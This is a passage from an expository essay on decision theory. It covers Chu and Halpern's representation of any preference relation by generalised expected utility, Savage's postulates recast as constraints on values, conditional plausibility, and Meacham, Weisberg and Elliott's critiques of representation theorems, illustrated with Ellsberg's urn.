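The formula groups the states in which an act yields the same utility. Working state by state gives the same result if the representation is additive, meaning that Pl(X or Y) ⊗ u equals (Pl(X) ⊗ u) ⊕ (Pl(Y) ⊗ u) for any two non-empty events X and Y that cannot both happen. Lower probabilities are not additive in this sense under ordinary arithmetic. In Ellsberg's urn, they give a bet on "black or yellow" a value of 2/3 if we group the two colours and 0 if we don't.

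### The urn with pairs of probabilities

Suppose the agent's beliefs about the urn are a pair of priors for red, black and yellow: (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 0). The plausibility of an event is the pair of probabilities the two priors give it, and we add and multiply pairs one coordinate at a time. The value of an act is then its pair of expected utilities.

| Bet paying 1 if the ball is | Value | Smaller coordinate |
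|---|---|---|
| red | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| black | (0, 2/3) | 0 |
| red or yellow | (1, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |

We still have to choose how to compare pairs. We could count one pair as at least as good as another only if both its coordinates are at least as large, in which case the agent ranks neither red above black nor black above red. Or we could compare only the smaller coordinates, which gives worst-case choice and the preferences that Ellsberg described. Agents who follow these two rules have the same beliefs, utilities and arithmetic, and differ only in how they compare the results. Under either rule, the two priors give the same rankings as the full set would, because an act's expected utility is linear in the number of black balls, which ranges from 0 to 60.

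### A representation for every agent

Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts has a representation of this kind, provided the agent finds each act at least as good as itself. Their proof uses each event as its own plausibility and each outcome as its own utility. They define X ⊗ c as the set of all pairs (s, c) where s is a state in X, and ⊕ as set union.

For a bet on red, {red} ⊗ 1 is the pair (red, 1), and {black, yellow} ⊗ 0 contains the pairs (black, 0) and (yellow, 0). Their union lists what the bet yields in every state, which is the bet itself. Every act is therefore its own expected utility, and we can compare these values exactly as the agent compares the acts. If the agent prefers a bet on red to one on black, black to yellow, and yellow to red, the values form the same cycle. If it leaves two acts unranked, their values are unranked too.

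The proof assumes that an act is just a function from states to outcomes. Suppose Alice prefers carrying her red umbrella to carrying her blue one, but we list only the outcomes "getting wet" and "staying dry". Both acts then correspond to the same function, so they have the same generalised expected utility and no representation can capture her preference.

The representation is not unique, since an agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates has the one just described as well as the usual one with real numbers. Chu and Halpern show that every preference relation still has a representation even if we require the representation to be additive, or require that combining two values with the same third value preserve their order. They also prove the stronger result that a single expectation domain and a single plausibility measure can be used to represent every preference relation on a given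 set of acts. Only the utility function varies, and it labels every outcome with the agent's entire preference relation. The agent with cyclic preferences and an agent that maximises expected utility can thus have the same "beliefs", so we can't infer anything about what either agent believes from the plausibility measure in such a representation.

### Savage's postulates as constraints on values

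Chu and Halpern then restrict the representation by matching each of Savage's first six postulates with a condition on the values that acts can have. In the table, an act's value on an event is the result of applying the formula to the states in that event alone.

| Postulate | Matching condition |
|---|---|
| P1, completeness | Any two values of acts are comparable. |
| P1, transitivity | The comparison of these values is transitive. |
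| P2 | If two acts have different values on an event and the same value outside it, changing the shared value never changes their ranking. |
| P3 | On any event that matters to the agent, replacing one utility by another raises or lowers the total as the ranking of the two utilities would suggest. |
| P4 | Which of two events makes the more valuable bet does not depend on the prizes. |
| P5 | Some utility is strictly better than another. |
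| P6 | If one act's value is strictly better than another's, then for any utility the states divide into finitely many events so small that putting this utility into either act on any one of them preserves the ranking. |

If the agent ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes, each postulate holds exactly when its corresponding condition does, though for P2, P3 and P6 the representation must also be additive. We can impose any subset of the conditions, such as all except completeness.

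The urn illustrates this for P2. On "not yellow", a bet on red has the value (1/3, 1/3) and a bet on black has (0, 2/3). Worst-case choice compares the smaller coordinates. If yellow pays nothing, it adds (0, 0) to both bets, so the smaller coordinates are 1/3 and 0, and red ranks higher. If yellow pays 1, it adds (2/3, 0) to both, so the smaller coordinates are 1/3 and 2/3, and black ranks higher. Worst-case choice therefore violates P2. Comparing pairs coordinate by coordinate satisfies P2, because adding the same pair to both sides doesn't change the comparison, but it violates completeness.

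If all six conditions hold, the preferences also have the representation that Savage's theorem gives, which may differ from the original one. When each act is its own value, for example, the condition for P2 just restates P2. The conditions are more informative when we have chosen the plausibilities and operations for an independent reason, as we did with the pairs.

### Representing a decision rule

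A decision rule takes an agent's utilities, and usually its beliefs, and returns a preference relation. To represent a rule, we therefore need a method that works for every set of beliefs and utilities the rule accepts. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, require the method to leave those beliefs and utilities unchanged, so it can adjust only the operations and the comparison of values. For example, comparing values by their smallest coordinates represents the maxmin rule for any set of priors.

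Some decision rules don't use beliefs, so we are free to choose the plausibilities when we represent them. One is minimax regret. An act's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best available act, and the rule selects the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose an agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if a ball is red and 0 otherwise, and a sure 0.4. The sure amount has a regret of 0.6 if the ball is red, and the bet has a regret of 0.4 if it isn't, so the rule selects the bet. Chu and Halpern represent the rule by letting ⊕ take the smaller of two values and letting p ⊗ u be u − log p. To get an event's plausibility, they subtract the best utility available anywhere from the best available in that event, then raise e to the power of the difference. Red then has plausibility 1, and "not red" has e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The bet is worth 0.6, the smaller of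 1 and 0.6, and the sure amount is worth 0.4, so each act is worth 1 minus its largest regret.

These plausibilities are not degrees of belief. Adding an option that paid 1 on black would raise the plausibility of "not red" from 0.55 to 1, even though the agent would have learned nothing about the ball.

Chu and Halpern prove that a rule has a representation exactly when it meets two conditions. It must rank acts of constant utility by that utility, and it must treat two acts alike if they yield each utility with the same plausibility. For rules without beliefs, the second condition applies to two acts whose utilities match in every state. Choquet expected utility fails the second condition. Suppose there are three states, and a belief function gives 1 to any event containing both the first and second states, and 0 to every other event. One act yields utilities 1, 2 and 3 in the three states,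 and another yields 3, 2 and 1. Both acts yield each utility with plausibility 0, so the generalised formula can't distinguish them. The Choquet rule starts with an act's lowest utility and adds each increase to the next utility level, multiplied by the belief that the act yields at least that level. It values the first act at 1 and the second at 2, because the second yields at least 2 in both of the first two states.

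We can represent almost every rule, including this one, if we may change the beliefs and utilities while preserving their order. Chu and Halpern attach each event to its plausibility and each outcome to its utility, so that any two different acts remain distinguishable.

### Conditional plausibility

The formula describes a single choice and does not tell the agent how to learn. Halpern, in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, defines a plausibility Pl(A | E) for every event A and every event E that the agent can condition on. For each E this must be a plausibility measure, with the same lowest and highest values whatever E is, and only the part of A inside E may count. These requirements allow the agent's plausibilities after one piece of news to be unrelated to those after another. Halpern's algebraic conditions supply the connection:

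- if A and B cannot both happen, Pl(A or B | E) = Pl(A | E) ⊕ Pl(B | E);
- Pl(A and B | E) = Pl(A | B and E) ⊗ Pl(B | E);
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕;
- if a ⊗ c is no greater than b ⊗ c, and c is not the lowest plausibility, then a is no greater than b.

In these conditions, both operations combine plausibilities with each other. The last two conditions only need to hold for plausibilities that can occur together in the relevant way. Halpern also requires that if A has more than the lowest plausibility given E, the agent can condition on "A and E".

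For probabilities, ⊗ is multiplication. If E contains every state, the second condition becomes P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), and dividing by P(B) gives the ratio formula. Several other measures satisfy the conditions with different operations.

| Measure | ⊕ | ⊗ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | sum | product |
| Ranking function, which gives degrees of surprise | the smaller | sum |
| Possibility measure, on a scale from 0 to 1 | the larger | product or the smaller, depending on the conditioning rule |
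| List of priors | sum for each prior | product for each prior |

A ranking function gives unsurprising events the rank 0 and more surprising ones higher whole numbers, which we can read as exponents of an infinitesimal ε. The librarian who gave the desk a weight of ε and the returns cart 2ε would rank both at 1 and the shelf at 0. When she learns that the book is not on the shelf, she subtracts the rank of that news, which is 1, from the ranks of the desk and the cart, leaving both at 0. She can still learn from news she had considered almost impossible, but she cannot tell from the ranks that the cart was twice as likely as the desk.

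Lower probabilities don't satisfy the conditions, because 0 ⊕ 0 would have to equal 0 for black and the impossible event, but 2/3 for black and yellow.

A list of priors avoids this by keeping each prior's probabilities separate. After the urn agent learns "not yellow", its plausibilities are (1, 1/3) for red and (0, 2/3) for black. If it learns "black" instead, Halpern marks the first prior's entry as undefined, because that prior gave black probability zero. A fair coin that is independent of the colour then has a 1/2 chance of heads under the only remaining prior. Requiring positive expected value under every prior would have left the agent with no opinion about the coin.

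The conditions don't guarantee dynamic consistency, since an agent that compares only the smallest coordinates may still abandon its plans. Choices in several stages also need more axioms, which *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) adds for cases in which the prize in one lottery is another lottery. If the agent receives the second lottery with plausibility p, and that lottery yields a utility with plausibility q, the result must be the same as receiving the utility directly with plausibility p ⊗ q.

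### What does a theorem that fits every agent show?

Chu and Halpern's first theorem rules out no behaviour and gives no guidance on what to choose, so a critic could call it empty. They reply that its generality is "a feature, not a bug", since they want a language for stating and comparing decision rules, to which we can add constraints one at a time. The urn supports this reply, because with the same pairs of numbers we could see exactly which of Savage's postulates each agent gave up. But they also write that every agent behaves as if it had measured its beliefs with a plausibility measure. This is true, but it tells us little about an agent's beliefs when the same measure can serve for every agent.

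Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that a unique representation would not solve the problem. They criticise the use of theorems like Savage's to define degrees of belief and utility, or to prove that people ought to maximise expected utility. A person can be represented as having beliefs and desires they don't have, just as a cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller. Suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Savage's theorem would still assign Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match what he believes and desires.

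Such a mind would be impossible if beliefs and desires had to match preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that this is an extra assumption and see no good way to support it. As a claim about actual people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer, and experiments also find violations of transitivity and independence. If the claim covers only people who satisfy all the axioms, we have never observed such people and can't say how their minds work. If we define belief and utility as whatever the theorem assigns, everyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so advising them to do so is pointless.

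The argument that we ought to maximise expected utility has the same gap. Suppose drinking a glass of good whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences satisfy the axioms, they match those of some possible person who maximises expected utility, but Jones himself does not maximise it. We could conclude only that people should act as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorem would then add nothing to the argument, because this conclusion amounts to the starting assumption that people's preferences should satisfy the axioms.

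Savage's theorem is also compatible with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, and probability 1 with infinity. A probability of 1/3 becomes −0.5 and 2/3 becomes 1, so the new numbers aren't additive, but they put all events in the same order and fit the same preferences between bets. Lyle Zynda has suggested treating the two sets of numbers as different notations for one state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg object that only the order of the agent's beliefs would then be real, so we could no longer say that the agent considers one event much more likely than another. Chu and Halpern's order-preserving representations of decision rules lose the same information.

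Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, points out that uniqueness always depends on a chosen decision rule and on assumptions about the functions it uses. He adds that theorems built on Savage's acts assign probabilities only to events made up of states, so they omit the agent's beliefs about what it will do and what will result. Chu and Halpern's theorem has this limitation too.

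Meacham and Weisberg discuss theorems about expected utility and set other kinds of theorem aside. Their objection still applies to anyone who infers real beliefs from a plausibility measure, but it does not affect the use of generalised expected utility to compare decision rules.

### A theorem for people who make mistakes

In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017), Elliott tries to bring representation theorems closer to human psychology. He agrees that existing theorems describe ideal agents, but he knows of no argument that a better one is impossible. He thinks a useful theorem would have axioms that ordinary people satisfy in ordinary conditions, a decision rule they plausibly follow, and few assumptions about the form of their beliefs.

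Elliott therefore considers only outcomes and simple gambles that yield one outcome if a proposition P is true and another if it is false. Following Frank Ramsey's work from the 1920s, he first looks for propositions that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. If the agent prefers a trip to a book, but doesn't mind which of them it gets when P is true and which when P is false, its credence in P must be 1/2. As in Bradley's theory, such propositions let us compare differences in utility. The agent finds "a if P, d if not" at least as good as "b if P, c if not" exactly when a exceeds b by at least as much as c exceeds d. Once we have a utility scale, the credence in any other proposition P is

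Cr(P) = [U(gamble) − U(worse outcome)] / [U(better outcome) − U(worse outcome)],

where the gamble yields the better outcome if P is true.

Elliott proves that, given his axioms, exactly one credence function fits these preferences, and utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The credences in P and not-P must sum to 1, but the theorem doesn't require additivity. It can therefore represent the urn agent with credences of 1/3 in red, 1/3 in black and 1/2 in yellow. This agent's credence in "not yellow" is 1/2, even though its credences in red and black sum to 2/3.

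The theorem also allows an agent to be more confident of red than of "not yellow", as it might be if it overlooked that red implies "not yellow". No plausibility measure permits this, because an event must be at least as plausible as any event it contains. Chu and Halpern can still represent the agent's preferences, but only by attributing the mistake to something other than its beliefs.

Elliott's axioms remain demanding. The agent must be able to compare all the outcomes and gambles under consideration, which he admits is implausible for many people, and the credence we calculate must not depend on which prizes we use. He also assumes that the agent is neutral towards risk in these gambles. We have to know in advance which propositions the agent has credences about, since we can't infer this from its preferences. Elliott thinks preferences don't fully determine beliefs, because beliefs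 also respond to perception and reasoning. The theorem doesn't establish whether people actually maximise expected utility when they face such simple gambles, which is a question for psychology.
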